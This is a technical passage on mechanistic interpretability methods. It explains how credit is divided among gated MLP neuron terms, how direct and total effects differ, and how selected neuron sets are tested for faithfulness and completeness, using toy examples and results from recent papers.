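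Ernst, Linhardt and colleagues (2026) work through a similar case in *Distributed Sparse Interventions in Language Models*. They build x² by copying x and multiplying the copies, then shift x itself by δ₁ and one of the copies by δ₂. The joint effect equals the two separate effects plus δ₁δ₂. With x = 3 and both shifts equal to 1, the separate effects are 7 and 3, and the joint effect is 11. Gradients at the starting point give estimates of 6 and 3. Recomputing the gradient after applying δ₂ raises the estimate for δ₁ to 7, which recovers the interaction but still misses δ₁². Such errors also matter in real models. In Llama 3.2 (3B), some of the 16 attention-head neurons that a gradient method rated most helpful for translating English into French lowered the correct answer's logit when shifted.

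### Sharing the interaction equally

The interaction term appears only when both factors change, so there is no natural way to assign it to either one, and noising and denoising assign it differently. Denoising restores only the gate value in the ablated run, which changes neuron 2 from 2 × 2 = 4 to 3 × 2 = 6, so the gate's contribution is +2. Noising puts the baseline gate value into the clean run, which changes the neuron from 3 × 1 = 3 to 2 × 1 = 2, so the gate's contribution is +1. For the up value, the same two tests give −2 and −3. For each factor, the two results differ by the size of the interaction.

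Averaging the two tests gives the gate 1.5 and the up value −2.5, which add up to −1. It amounts to giving each factor half of the interaction:

gate share = Δg u′ + ½ Δg Δu = Δg (u + u′)/2

up share = g′ Δu + ½ Δg Δu = Δu (g + g′)/2

These are the Shapley values of the two factors. In cooperative game theory, the Shapley value divides a joint payoff among the players by averaging what each one adds on joining, over every order in which they could join. With two factors there are only two orders. The gate adds Δg u′ if it changes first and Δg u if it changes second, so the average is Δg (u + u′)/2, the gate share above.

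The Shapley value is the only rule that divides up the whole total, treats interchangeable players alike, gives nothing to a player that never makes a difference, and adds up across separate games. Those are reasonable conditions for a fair division, but nothing in the network requires them. Summing all the "gate" shares is meaningful in a SwiGLU layer but not in a bilinear layer, where "gate" and "up" are only labels.

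Vicidomini applies the same split to pairs of true and false sentences instead of clean and ablated runs, using the gate output after the nonlinearity. On real data, the two shares together matched the full difference to a relative error of 7.4 × 10⁻⁸. Gemma-2 requires a third share for the change in the RMS that divides the layer's output. Vicidomini does not split mixture-of-experts layers, because two sentences sent to different experts have no shared gate or up value to compare.

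Gradient methods that trace credit backwards involve the same choice, usually with zero as an implicit baseline. Multiplying each factor by its gradient gives g·u for the gate and u·g for the up value, so the neuron's value is counted twice. *MambaLRP* (2024), which studies a different architecture with similar gates, calls this a "spurious doubling". *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) shows that the doubling recurs at every gated MLP on a path, so a path through ten of them would get 1,024 times its proper credit.

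Both works use the half rule, which halves the gradient through the product. With a zero baseline, Δg = g and Δu = u, so the whole value is interaction and each factor gets half. The half rule is therefore the Shapley split for that baseline. Integrated gradients averages the gradient along a straight line from the baseline to the clean run. It gives the same split for a bilinear neuron because the gradient changes at a constant rate along the line, but it usually needs several backward passes, while the half rule needs one.

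Unequal splits can also avoid double counting. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) describes a "signal-take-all" rule that gives all the credit to the factor carrying the content and none to the gate. Golden assigns credit the same way by freezing the gates. Any two weights that add up to 1 preserve the total, so we need experiments to find out whether some weights work better than others.

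### Testing unequal weights

*Layer-wise Target Propagation* ran such a comparison. The method starts from the output vector of the token it wants to explain and carries that vector backwards through the model. At each gated neuron, it gives a weight p to the route through the up reading and 1 − p to the route through the gate. The value of p changes how much credit goes to the earlier components that supplied each reading, but not the neuron's own score at that layer.

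For each p, the experiment ranked the components by score, then measured how much of the correct token's probability Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct retained after zeroing the top-ranked components and, separately, after zeroing everything else. A good ranking leaves little in the first case and much in the second, so the total score is the second measurement minus the first, averaged over different numbers of components. One test ranked the input tokens of IMDb film reviews. The other ranked attention heads and MLP neurons on indirect object identification (IOI), a set of template sentences that the model must complete with the right name. The attention weights stayed fixed in both tests.

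| Weight p on the up reading | IMDb, ranking input tokens | IOI, ranking heads and neurons |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (all credit to the gate) | 32.4 | 144.4 |
| 0.2 | 38.1 | 148.6 |
| 0.5 (equal split) | 38.3 | 87.7 |
| 1 (all credit to the up reading) | 26.2 | 45.0 |

The equal split was almost optimal for input tokens, where the best score was 38.9, at p = 0.4. It did badly for heads and neurons, where the best score was 153.4, at p = 0.1, and even sending all the credit through the gate beat the equal split by a wide margin. Giving all the credit to the up reading was the worst choice on both tasks, which is evidence against the signal-take-all rule for gated MLPs. *Layer-wise Target Propagation* keeps p = 0.5 as its default because it is balanced and works tolerably on both tasks, but recommends investigating task-specific weights.

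The IOI result is weaker evidence for favouring the gate than it looks. A score above 100 means that the selected components, on average, gave the correct name a higher probability than the full model did. This can happen when a ranking leaves out components that lower that probability. Because the score rewards finding components that help, the best-scoring p need not give the most accurate account of how much each component contributes in the full model. The result also comes from a single templated task and uses zero ablation. The method discards second-order interactions, and *Layer-wise Target Propagation* warns that it may be less accurate where components depend strongly on one another.

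### Freezing the gate or the up value

Vicidomini tested the split by intervening on the two branches. Along his truth direction, the separation between true and false sentences peaks and then weakens in later layers, partly because of the MLPs' outputs. To find out which branch was responsible, he took 250 pairs of true and false sentences that differ in one word. In the three layers after the peak, he replaced either the gate output or the up value at the last token with its average over the pair. That branch then had the same value for both sentences, while the rest of the MLP ran normally.

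This intervention closely matches the equal split. If both sentences have the average gate output, their neuron values differ only by that average times Δu, which is the up share. In the toy example, freezing neuron 2's gate value at 2.5 gives values of 2.5 in the clean run and 5 in the ablated run, a difference of −2.5. Freezing the up value instead leaves a difference of 1.5, the gate share. The match is exact only in the first frozen layer, because the freeze changes the inputs to the next two.

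The table shows the change in AUC after each freeze. AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen true sentence scores higher than a randomly chosen false one, so 0.5 means no separation.

| Model | Gate frozen | Up value frozen |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | +0.040 | +0.089 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | +0.008 | +0.064 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | +0.028 | +0.123 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | +0.056 | +0.122 |
| OLMo-2-1B | +0.045 | +0.114 |
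| Gemma-2-2b | +0.032 | +0.068 |
| TinyLlama-1.1B | +0.113 | +0.103 |

Freezing either branch improved the separation in every model. In six of them, freezing the up value helped two to eight times as much as freezing the gate, so most of the damage came through the up values. TinyLlama's two results are effectively tied, because they differ by 0.010 and Vicidomini gives a sampling error of about 0.022 for a single AUC at this sample size. He refitted the truth direction after each freeze, so the gains show that some direction separates the sentences better. This isn't quite the same as showing that the freeze removed a share of the change along the original direction.

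Vicidomini froze the gate by averaging it after its nonlinearity, and he reports that averaging before the nonlinearity reverses the sign of the result. Suppose a SwiGLU neuron has gate values of 3 and −3 on the two sentences. Its gate outputs are 2.86 and −0.14, which average to 1.36. Averaging the gate values first gives 0, and φ(0) = 0, so the neuron outputs 0 for both sentences. This also removes the effect of any difference in its up value, which the experiment was supposed to preserve.

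Vicidomini's finding that the up value matters more than the gate value is consistent with the high IOI scores for gate-heavy weights, because the two experiments use different baselines. *Layer-wise Target Propagation* in effect compares each neuron with zero, so the entire product depends on both factors. Vicidomini compares two nearly identical sentences, so a gate that opens equally for both is assigned no contribution, however much the neuron depends on it.

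## Tracing a term's contribution to a later layer or the model's output

A layer adds each neuron's term to the residual stream, which carries it to the final logits and to the inputs of every later attention and MLP layer. The term's direct effect is what it adds to the output if all later layers keep their values from the clean run. Its total effect is how much the output changes when those layers run again with the term altered. Direct effects take one dot product per neuron to compute and add up exactly. Researchers usually want the total effect, but it takes more computation to measure, and the total effects of separate terms generally don't sum to their combined effect.

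### Direct effects

Let r be the residual stream after the last layer, ρ its RMS, γ the gain of the final norm, and U_A and U_B the output vectors of two candidate tokens. With c = γ ⊙ (U_A − U_B), the model's preference for A over B is

logit(A) − logit(B) = c·r / ρ

Since r is a sum of everything the layers have written, neuron i's direct effect on this difference is

h_i (c·d_i) / ρ

The readout direction is therefore c/ρ, with ρ taken from the clean run. The direct effects of all neurons, attention heads and biases, plus the embedding's contribution, sum to the exact logit difference.

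The same formula gives what neuron i adds to the gate value of a neuron k in a later layer at the same token position, if k's gate weights w_k replace U_A − U_B and the gain and RMS come from the norm before k's layer. For the up value, v_k replaces U_A − U_B instead.

Chen, Plaat and van Stein (2026), in *Every Component Is a Lookup*, tested whether such readings predict what happens when a connection is cut. They scored each attention head and MLP layer by the size of the readings it adds to later MLPs, with a similar score for later attention layers. They subtracted each component's output from the inputs of those later layers and measured how much worse the model predicted ordinary text. In Pythia models from 160 million to 6.9 billion parameters, the rank correlation within each layer between a component's score and the loss in prediction quality was 0.72 to 0.96. The scores describe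 whole components in models with ungated MLPs, so this result is only indirect evidence for single gated neurons.

Gao and Gao (2026), in *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, used the exact sum to account for a model's answers. Their prompts list sentences with arbitrary labels such as "foo" and "bar", and the model has to label a new sentence. They measured the margin, the correct label's log-probability minus the wrong label's, in nats (natural-log units). With twelve examples in the prompt, Qwen3-4B's average margin was 0.68 nats, so the correct label was about twice as likely as the wrong one.

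| Source | Direct contribution to the margin | Change when the class is flipped |
|---|---|---|
| Attention, layers 30–35 | +0.66 | −1.12 |
| Attention, layers 21–29 | +0.14 | −0.36 |
| Late MLP layers | −0.11 | +0.25 |
| Whole model | +0.68 | −1.33 |

The late MLPs worked against both the correct answer and the change when the class flipped. Gao and Gao did not split these MLPs' entries further into neurons' product terms, though this could be done.

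Gao and Gao report that the sum of the recorded parts differed from the true margin by an average of 0.045 nats for Qwen and 0.048 for SmolLM3-3B. The models ran in bfloat16, so rounding probably explains much of this error. It is tolerable for groups of layers, but no single head in Qwen contributed more than 0.2 nats, and one neuron's term may be far smaller. Measuring single neurons this way would need float32.

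### When the final scale differs between runs

Comparing a clean run with an ablated baseline involves two values of ρ. Suppose the toy layer's terms are projected onto c, and the rest of the stream adds 10 in both runs. The RMS is 2 in the clean run and 2.5 after source b is removed.

| Part of the stream | Clean run | Ablated baseline | Difference | Difference using the clean scale for both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
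| Neuron 1 | 3.0 | 0 | +3.0 | +3.0 |
| Neuron 2 | 1.5 | 1.6 | −0.1 | −0.5 |
| Neuron 3 | −3.0 | 0 | −3.0 | −3.0 |
| Rest of the stream | 5.0 | 4.0 | +1.0 | 0 |
| Total | 6.5 | 5.6 | +0.9 | −0.5 |

The arithmetic in both difference columns is correct, but their totals have opposite signs. If each run keeps its own scale, the differences add up to the real change of +0.9, but the rest of the stream is assigned +1.0 even though it was identical in both runs. If both runs use the clean scale, only the terms that changed are assigned a difference, but the total leaves out the 1.4 that came from the change in scale. The clearest approach is to use one scale for all the terms and report the 1.4 as a separate entry. Using the average of 1/ρ over the two runs would split the interaction equally, as with the gate and up values.

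For small changes, the derivative of RMSNorm shows when the scale matters. Khemais (2026), in *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations*, works it out in full. Applied to a logit difference M, it means that adding a small vector δ to the final stream changes M by about

c·δ / ρ − M (r·δ) / ‖r‖²

The fixed-scale formula keeps only c·δ/ρ and omits the correction, which is M times the fraction by which δ lengthens the stream. The correction is zero when δ is perpendicular to the stream. When δ points along the stream, the correction cancels c·δ/ρ, so a term that seems to have a large direct effect hardly changes the output.

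### How far direct and total effects can differ

In Gao and Gao's experiments, two attention heads in layers 22 and 23 of Qwen, which compute the class of the new sentence, had a large total effect but almost no direct effect. Copying their outputs from a prompt with a sentence of the other class moved the margin by −0.53 nats. Nearly all of this effect passed through later attention layers. It shrank to −0.04 nats when Gao and Gao also held the attention queries in layers 24 to 35 at their clean values, and to −0.01 when they held the late MLPs as well.

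They ran a similar test on twenty "reader" heads, which look up the matching labels in the prompt. Replacing these heads' outputs with those from a prompt with a different class changed the margin by −1.08 nats. The effect shrank to −0.81 when the inputs to attention in the last six layers were held fixed, and to −0.39 when the inputs to those layers' MLPs were held fixed too. About a third of the effect reached the logits without passing through the last six layers. In Llama-3.2-3B, holding the late layers fixed increased the effect from −0.86 to −1.09, so the late layers in that model had been partly offsetting it.

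Direct effects also predicted the results of ablation poorly. Gao and Gao expected that removing the seven heads with the largest direct effects in the last six layers would cut the 0.68-nat margin by 0.3 to 0.5 nats. It fell by 0.16, with a 95% interval from a fall of 0.56 to a rise of 0.24. They count this as weak support for their account.

### Why total effects do not add up

Suppose a later unit squares the toy layer's output of 3, giving 9. Removing neuron 1 takes away 6 and leaves −3, whose square is also 9, so the result doesn't change. Removing neuron 2 takes away 3 and leaves 0, so the result falls by 9. Removing neuron 3 takes away −6 and leaves 9, whose square is 81, so the result rises by 72. If a neuron's effect is the amount the result falls when it is removed, the three effects are 0, 9 and −72, which add up to −63 instead of 9.

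Each effect is correct for removing one neuron while the other two stay in place. The effects aren't additive because squaring multiplies every pair of terms together, and removing either neuron of a pair removes their shared product. Removing neurons 1 and 3 together changes nothing, although removing neuron 3 alone has an effect of −72.

Shapley values for the three neurons, starting from an empty layer, add up to exactly 9. In this example, each neuron's share is its own term times the layer's total, which gives 18, 9 and −18. Integrated gradients gives the same shares when all three terms grow together from zero. The two methods agree because the function is quadratic, and they can disagree on other functions. If a unit cubes the sum of two terms, 2 and 1, the result is 27, which Shapley values split into 17 and 10 and integrated gradients splits into 18 and 9.

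The shares 18, 9 and −18 are one way to divide the output among the neurons, relative to a baseline in which none of them writes anything. Shares that add up to the output don't predict what removing a single neuron would do; the right numbers for that are 0, 9 and −72. Neuron 1, for example, has the joint-largest share in magnitude, but removing it does nothing.

### Methods for estimating the total effect

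The table shows the main methods, roughly in order of the compute they require, with their results for the squared output. The baseline for every method is zero.

| Method | Typical cost | What stays fixed | Results for neurons 1, 2 and 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times difference | Two forward passes and one backward pass for all terms | All later slopes, at their clean values | 36, 18, −36 |
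| Relevance patching (RelP) | The same | Norm scales, attention weights and parts of the nonlinearities | 18, 9, −18 |
| Integrated gradients, all terms together | Often 10 to 32 forward and backward passes | The straight path from baseline to clean run | 18, 9, −18 |
| Integrated gradients, one term at a time | The same again for each term | The other terms in the layer | 0, 9, −72 |
| Full recomputation | One forward pass per term | The other terms in the layer | 0, 9, −72 |
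| Path patching | At least one forward pass per path | Every route except the chosen path | 0, 9, −72 |

**Gradient times difference**, often called attribution patching, multiplies the change in each term by the output's slope at the clean run. It estimates the effect of every neuron in the model at once, and is accurate when the change is small or the later layers are nearly linear. In the toy example the slope is 6, and the estimates add up to 18, twice the true output.

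*Polymorphism Is Rotation* (McCann, 2026) compares these estimates with measured effects in five small transformers trained on Dyck-3, a task of tracking nested brackets of three types. McCann replaced the output of each of ten components with its mean and measured the change in loss. The correlations between estimate and measurement were −0.63, −0.22, −0.19, 0.11 and 0.59, so in three models higher estimates tended to go with lower measured effects. The same test on the six blocks of Pythia-70m gave a correlation of 0.05, and the estimates were ten to a hundred times too small.

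McCann's explanation is that gradients of the loss are small and noisy near the end of training. For product terms and zero ablation, the chain rule makes this precise. The estimated effect of neuron i on the average loss is the average of h_i d_i · ∂L/∂y, where ∂L/∂y is the gradient at the layer's output. The training gradient for the write vector d_i is the average of h_i ∂L/∂y, so the estimate is the dot product of d_i with that gradient, which optimisation pushes towards zero. In a well-trained model, every neuron's estimated effect on the average training loss should therefore be near zero, however much the model depends on that neuron.

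Training doesn't push the gradient of a logit difference to zero in the same way, but gradient estimates of effects on a logit difference can still be inaccurate. *RelP* (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) tested these estimates on 100 pairs of IOI prompts in which the two names swap roles. For the MLP outputs of GPT-2 Large, the estimates had a correlation of 0.006 with the measured patching effects.

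**Relevance patching**, their alternative, raised that correlation to 0.956 with the same amount of compute. It keeps the difference between the two runs but replaces the ordinary gradient with one that holds constant the divisor in each norm, the attention weights, and the factor Φ(x) in GELU(x) = xΦ(x), or the matching factor in SiLU. At a gated product it uses the half rule, which also applies to the toy example because squaring multiplies a number by itself, and cuts the slope there from 6 to 3.

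RelP beat ordinary gradients in all eight models tested, from Pythia-70M to Qwen2-7B, though by less on attention outputs. GPT-2 has no gated layers, so its 0.956 correlation comes from the other rules and is not evidence for the half rule. Correlation also ignores scale. Removing source b from the toy layer raises its output from 3 to 4, so the squared output rises by 7. The ordinary gradient at the clean run estimates a rise of 6, but RelP estimates only 3. The half rule divides a whole product correctly when the baseline is zero, but for a small change it halves the true slope at every gated layer on the path. For closely matched prompts, RelP scores are therefore safer for ranking terms than for predicting changes in logits, and the scores of terms at different depths may not be comparable.

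**Integrated gradients** handles curved functions better than a single gradient because it uses gradients from the whole path. The effect it measures depends on whether the terms are moved together or one at a time. McCann moved one component at a time, and the results correlated with measured ablation effects at above 0.9995 on all five Dyck-3 models and at 0.98 on Pythia-70m. As he points out, the calculation must return the measured ablation effect if it uses enough steps, so this agreement is a check on the code and not evidence that an account of the mechanism is right. For a single term, running the ablation usually takes less compute.

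When the terms change together, integrated gradients can score every term in the layer with a few dozen passes, and the scores add up to the total change in the output. It can mislead because points along the path may be unlike anything the model produces on real text. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues also compared it with RelP for finding groups of features behind subject–verb agreement in Pythia-70M. RelP's groups preserved the model's behaviour about as well as those from integrated gradients with ten steps.

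**Full recomputation** changes one term by setting its neuron's value to the baseline, then runs all the later layers. This measures the total effect on that prompt without approximation, but the result depends on the baseline, and later layers may compensate for the missing term. Doing this for every neuron in a large model takes a lot of compute, so it is often practical to choose candidates with RelP or gradients and fully recompute only those.

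**Path patching** measures how much of a total effect follows one route. As Chen and colleagues describe it, the researcher replaces the value passed along one connection with its value on a contrasting prompt, then measures what changes downstream. Suppose the toy layer's output reaches the logits both directly and through the squaring unit, so the final output is 3 + 9 = 12. Neuron 3's effect is −6 directly and −72 through the squaring unit. These add up to its total effect of −78 because the two routes are combined only by addition. The effects might not add up to the total if both routes fed another nonlinear layer.

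A neuron can affect the output through a huge number of paths, so path patching works best when there are only a few to test. A small effect along one path doesn't show that the neuron is unimportant, since it may act through other paths. The method also needs a suitable contrasting prompt, and some behaviours don't have an obvious one.

### Whether effects within one layer add

Liu, Li and Wu (2026), in *Perturbation Probing*, rank neurons by the change in each neuron's value between two prompts, multiplied by the projection of its write vector onto a readout direction. They estimate the change in a logit gap by summing these products over all MLP neurons. The estimate is approximate because it leaves out attention heads and the final norm. It also assumes that ablating one neuron doesn't change another's contribution. They argue that this holds within a layer because each SwiGLU neuron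 computes its value from the same input, independently of the others.

With the text fixed, removing one neuron can't change the input to its own layer, so every other neuron in the layer keeps its value. Even so, removing several neurons together may not change the output by the sum of their separate effects.

| Quantity measured | Do the effects of neurons in one layer add? |
|---|---|
| The layer's output, before any norm on that output | Exactly |
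| The logit difference, with later layers and all later norm scales held fixed | Exactly |
| The logit difference, with only the final scale recomputed | Approximately |
| The logit difference, with all later layers recomputed | Approximately, and sometimes not at all |

The last case can fail badly. Neurons 1 and 3 of the toy layer compute their values independently, and their separate effects on the squared output add up to −72, but their joint effect is zero.

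Liu and colleagues tested whether neurons' effects add up by ablating them singly and in pairs. They measured the discrepancy as the difference between the joint effect and the sum of the separate effects, divided by the joint effect. The tests covered 105 pairs in four models, and on Qwen3-4B the mean discrepancy was 0.022 for neurons with measurable effects. This is good evidence that pairs of such neurons are nearly additive in that model, but not that larger sets are. A set of 50 neurons contains 1,225 pairs. If all 50 had equal effects and every pair had a 2.2% discrepancy in the same direction, the discrepancies would add up to about as much as the 50 effects themselves. Discrepancies with mixed signs would largely cancel, and Liu and colleagues report negligible coherent interaction among their highest-ranked neurons. Ablating a whole set at once and comparing the result with the sum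 of the separate effects shows whether that set is additive.

### Interactions across layers

Neurons in different layers don't even have independent values, because a later neuron reads what earlier layers wrote. The simplest case is an attention head and the MLP right after it, which Khemais analyses exactly. Let g(r) be the output of the MLP, including its input norm, when the stream is r. Ablating the head removes a vector η from the stream, so the MLP's output changes by

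g(r − η) − g(r)

A calculation that keeps the MLP at its clean value misses this change. If source b in the toy example is the head's output, ablating it raises the MLP's output from 3 to 4. The error is larger if neuron 3 is ablated too. Freezing the other neurons at their clean values predicts an output of 6 + 3 = 9, but recomputing them gives 0 from neuron 1 and 4 from neuron 2, so the real output is 4.

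Khemais writes the change as a gradient term plus a remainder that shrinks with the square of η. The remainder need not be small for a realistic ablation. In the toy layer, the gradient predicts that removing source b will raise the output by 4, but the true rise is 1.

The interaction is exactly zero when only the MLP is ablated, because the MLP's input hasn't changed. If more layers follow the MLP, this holds only when both sides of the comparison recompute them. Those layers may still respond strongly to the ablation, so the MLP's direct and total effects can differ.

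To see how much the interaction matters in practice, Khemais trained five small transformers on a synthetic recall task and ablated 39 combinations of heads and MLPs. The larger the interaction, the less often the additive calculation predicted the ablated model's answer, with a rank correlation of −0.83. In the first 14 combinations, a cut-off in interaction size seemed to separate good predictions from bad ones, but nine of the full 39 did not fit it, so Khemais withdrew it. A large interaction is a useful warning that an additive estimate may be wrong, but there is no known threshold at which these estimates become unsafe.

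The interaction between two components further apart can be measured with four runs: one clean, one without each component, and one without both. It equals the joint effect minus the two separate effects. *Cross-Layer Interaction under Weight-Space Ablation* (Khemais, 2026) measured it between components that help Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct choose the right name in IOI sentences. It was nonzero for three of the five name pairs tested, and the paper found no rule that predicts its sign from the separate effects. The paper also derived an upper bound on how strongly one attention head responds to a change in its input. The version that uses only the weights was typically about 100,000 times too large, so doing the four runs is far more informative than calculating a bound.

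### Large contributions with little causal role

Chen and colleagues developed a method that starts from the target logit and passes credit backwards through the whole model, holding attention weights and MLP activations at their values in the clean run. On IOI in GPT-2 small, they compared its results with three types of connection that earlier work had established by path patching. For each type, the expected group of heads appeared among the sources in at least 95% of tests, with a median rank of 3 or better. Tracing contributions can therefore identify components that matter causally.

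It also gave high credit to first-layer components on every prompt, whether or not it involved the task. To separate these from components specific to the task, Chen and colleagues compared the IOI prompts with matched controls that removed the task. They counted how often each component appeared among the sources of a known connection. In layers 2 to 6, the components that path patching had identified appeared 30 to 70 percentage points less often on the controls, while the strongest other components appeared at most 19 points less often. In the first layer, neither group changed much. Chen and colleagues compare this to a bias term.

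The same comparison works for product terms. It uses the control prompt as a patched baseline, so a term that has the same value on both prompts gets a contribution of zero, however large it is. A term that changes between the prompts may still have no causal role, if later layers don't use it or other terms cancel it.

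## Testing whether the selected terms drive the behaviour

Ranking neurons by contribution gives a guess about which ones drive a behaviour. To test the guess, a researcher changes those neurons' values on new prompts and measures the effect. Removing the neurons shows whether the model needs them, and keeping only those neurons shows whether they are enough. Some very small sets have done well on these tests, but a set can also pass for the wrong reasons or fail even though it matters.

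### The procedure

1. Choose a measure of the behaviour, such as the logit difference between two answers, and a baseline value for ablated neurons.
2. Divide the prompts into two groups. Use one group to rank the candidate neurons and decide how many to select, then fix the list.
3. On the other group, set the selected neurons to their baseline values and let the rest of the model run normally.
4. On the same prompts, keep the selected neurons and set all the other candidates to their baseline values.
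5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 with many random sets that have the same number of neurons in each layer and terms of similar size.

Let m(M) be the measure in the full model and m(∅) its value when every candidate is at its baseline. Let m(C) be its value when only the selected set C is running, and m(C̄) its value when only the other candidates are. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* uses two scores:

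faithfulness = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

completeness = (m(C̄) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

A perfect set has a faithfulness of 1 and a completeness of 0, so lower completeness is better. *Slaying the Hydra* (2026) instead reports a score called "kill", which reaches 1 when removing the set does as much damage as removing every candidate.

If the neurons' effects are additive, faithfulness and completeness always sum to 1, so step 4 adds information to step 3 only when the neurons interact.

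| Faithfulness | Completeness | What it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | The set carries the behaviour, relative to the chosen baseline |
| 1 | 1 | The set is enough, but other neurons can replace it |
| 0 | 0 | The behaviour needs the set together with neurons outside it |
| 0 | 1 | The set is neither needed nor enough |

If a later neuron responds fully when either of two terms is present, each term scores 1 on its own. If the neuron instead multiplies the two terms, each scores 0 on its own, given a zero baseline. Faithfulness can also exceed 1, which means the excluded neurons were lowering the measure overall.

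The toy layer shows why the test needs new prompts. At (2, 1) its three terms are 6, 3 and −6, so neuron 2 alone gives the full output of 3, and removing it leaves 0. With a zero baseline, neuron 2 gets perfect scores, with a faithfulness of 1 and a completeness of 0, but only because the other two terms cancel. At (2, −1) the terms are −6, 3 and 2, which sum to −1, so neuron 2 has a faithfulness of −3 and a completeness of 4.

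### Fair comparisons

In a layer with thousands of neurons, a few chosen at random may write almost nothing on a given token. Removing them then has little effect, and any set of active neurons seems important by comparison. Random sets should therefore match the selected set in both the number of neurons per layer and the approximate lengths of their terms, |h_i|‖d_i‖. They should not also match the terms' projections onto the readout direction, because the ranking selected neurons for those projections.

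The number of random sets limits how strong the evidence can be. If the selected set beats all N random sets, the p-value is 1/(N + 1), which is 0.5 for one random set, about 0.01 for 100 and 0.001 for 1,000.

Even a good p-value is weak evidence that the selected terms drive the behaviour. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) compared each of 75 circuits, made of connections between components, with 100 random sets of the same size, and every circuit beat all of its random sets. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) also checked the selection itself by repeating it on three different sets of prompts. Between pairs of runs, 80% to 100% of the connections found in either run were found in both. A neuron ranking that changed completely between prompt sets would be poor evidence about a mechanism, however well each version scored.

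Scores also vary with the choice of test prompts. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) resampled test sets of 200 prompts and measured how much the faithfulness of an unchanged circuit varied. On sequence-completion tasks, the noise was between 2.8 and 7.5 percentage points, so a gap of a few points between two sets of neurons may be due to the choice of prompts.

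The choice of baseline can decide the outcome of the keep-only test. When Gao and Gao used one replacement value for the other attention heads, their named heads did no better than a random set or no heads at all. When they used resampled values, the named heads alone fell 0.28 short of the full model's margin of 0.55, compared with 0.65 for random heads from the same layers and 0.69 for no heads.

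Patching between matched prompts can't detect a part of the model that has the same values on both prompts, even if the model needs that part for the task. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) describes a coding task in which both prompts of a pair use the same variable name. Patching between them misses the part of the model that copies the name, although the model needs it to complete the code.

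What a high score shows also depends on which parts of the model the test leaves unmodified. *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026) replaced unselected neurons with their averages over separate prompts, but left every attention head and all MLP neurons before layer 16 intact. A high score on that test shows that the selected neurons are enough when the attention heads and earlier MLP layers run normally.

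### The evidence for small sets

*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* tested neurons in Llama 3.1 8B on subject–verb agreement, using four sentence templates. The shortest template gives phrases such as "The parents", after which the model should prefer "are" to "is". In two of the others, words separate the subject from its verb, as in "The secretaries near the cars". For each template, the paper selected neurons on 300 pairs of singular and plural sentences and tested them on 40 new pairs, using mean ablation and the logit difference between the two verb forms.

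With neurons ranked by RelP, about 200 gave nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness. That is less than 0.05% of the model's roughly 459,000 MLP neurons, even though the count treats the same neuron at two token positions as two neurons.

With RelP as the ranking method, the neuron sets were about as small as sets of features from sparse autoencoders, which are learned dictionaries of directions. With integrated gradients, the neuron sets were somewhat larger than the feature sets. Using the entries of the MLP's output vector instead of its hidden neurons required sets about 100 times larger. Gemma-2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters showed the same pattern.

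These results are strong but support only a narrow claim. When the candidates are MLP neurons, the attention heads keep running, so the scores describe only the part of the behaviour that disappears when every MLP neuron is set to its mean. Grammatical number in fixed templates is also a simple behaviour. A short list of neurons doesn't explain how they work together. In a further test that selected connections among 1,000 neurons, exceeding 80% faithfulness took about 100,000 connections.

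A case study in the same paper used the question "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" The researchers used RelP to select 257 neurons in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, then chose 23 with meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital". They multiplied each group's values by a factor between −4 and 4. For five of the six groups, this changed the model's top answer in ways that fitted the group's description. Suppressing the "Texas" group, for example, made the model name the capital of a different state. Changing the value of one "say a capital" neuron switched the top answer from the capital to the state in most of 50 similar questions.

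This shows that the neurons can control the answer. It is weaker evidence of how much they normally contribute, because values multiplied by −4 may be unlike anything the neurons produce on real text.

In *Mixture of Wide Experts*, Mankash, Prasad and colleagues (2026) removed only four units from a model designed to have readable ones. Each expert in their 19-layer model writes to a single coordinate (one entry) of the layer's output. An expert has eight SwiGLU neurons, so each coordinate is the sum of eight product terms, multiplied by a router weight. On the prompt "A right angle is 90", zeroing four coordinates lowered the logit for "degrees" by 1.790. When 1,000 random groups matched by layer were zeroed instead, the 95th percentile was a fall of 0.148.

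The model still predicted "degrees", and the probability of that token fell only from 0.715 to 0.670. If the other logits had stayed the same, the fall of 1.790 in the "degrees" logit would have cut the probability to about 0.30. The log-odds of "degrees" fell by only 0.21, so the competing logits must have fallen by nearly as much as the "degrees" logit. Most of the measured effect was not specific to "degrees", which is a good reason to use a logit difference rather than a single logit.

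Mankash and colleagues also selected the coordinates partly by their effects on the test prompt. They note that their p-value of 0.001 does not correct for this selection. The result shows that four coordinates can matter far more than random ones in a model built this way, but it is little evidence about neurons in ordinary models.

### When removal overstates a neuron's role

An essay by the company Goodfire describes removing 18 neurons from Qwen3-32B, which changed its answer to a riddle about *The Lion King* from "Scar" to "Simba". The probability of "Scar" fell to 0.24, whereas removing 18 random neurons from the same layers left it at 0.91. In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) investigated how much such a demonstration can show. He selected groups of 12 neurons in four models with 0.6 to 1.7 billion parameters and tested all 4,096 subsets of each group,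 changing values only at the last token of the prompt.

In his first experiment, he gave Qwen3-0.6B ten questions about capital cities, each with two possible answers. He chose the neurons whose removal most reduced the margin, which is the correct answer's logit minus the other answer's.

| What he changed | Fall in the margin |
|---|---|
| Selected neurons set to zero | 27% |
| Selected neurons set to their mean on other capital questions | 0% |
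| Selected neurons given values from another question with the same correct letter | 0% |
| Selected neurons given values from another question with the other correct letter | −1% |
| Random neurons set to zero | 0% |

The neurons in the group had nearly the same values on every question, so those values could not have indicated which city to choose. The model depended on the neurons as it might depend on a bias. Zero ablation alone would have made the group look like a success, because zeroing it had a larger effect than zeroing random neurons, its neurons' individual effects added up almost perfectly, and the margin fell by 24% on ten new questions.

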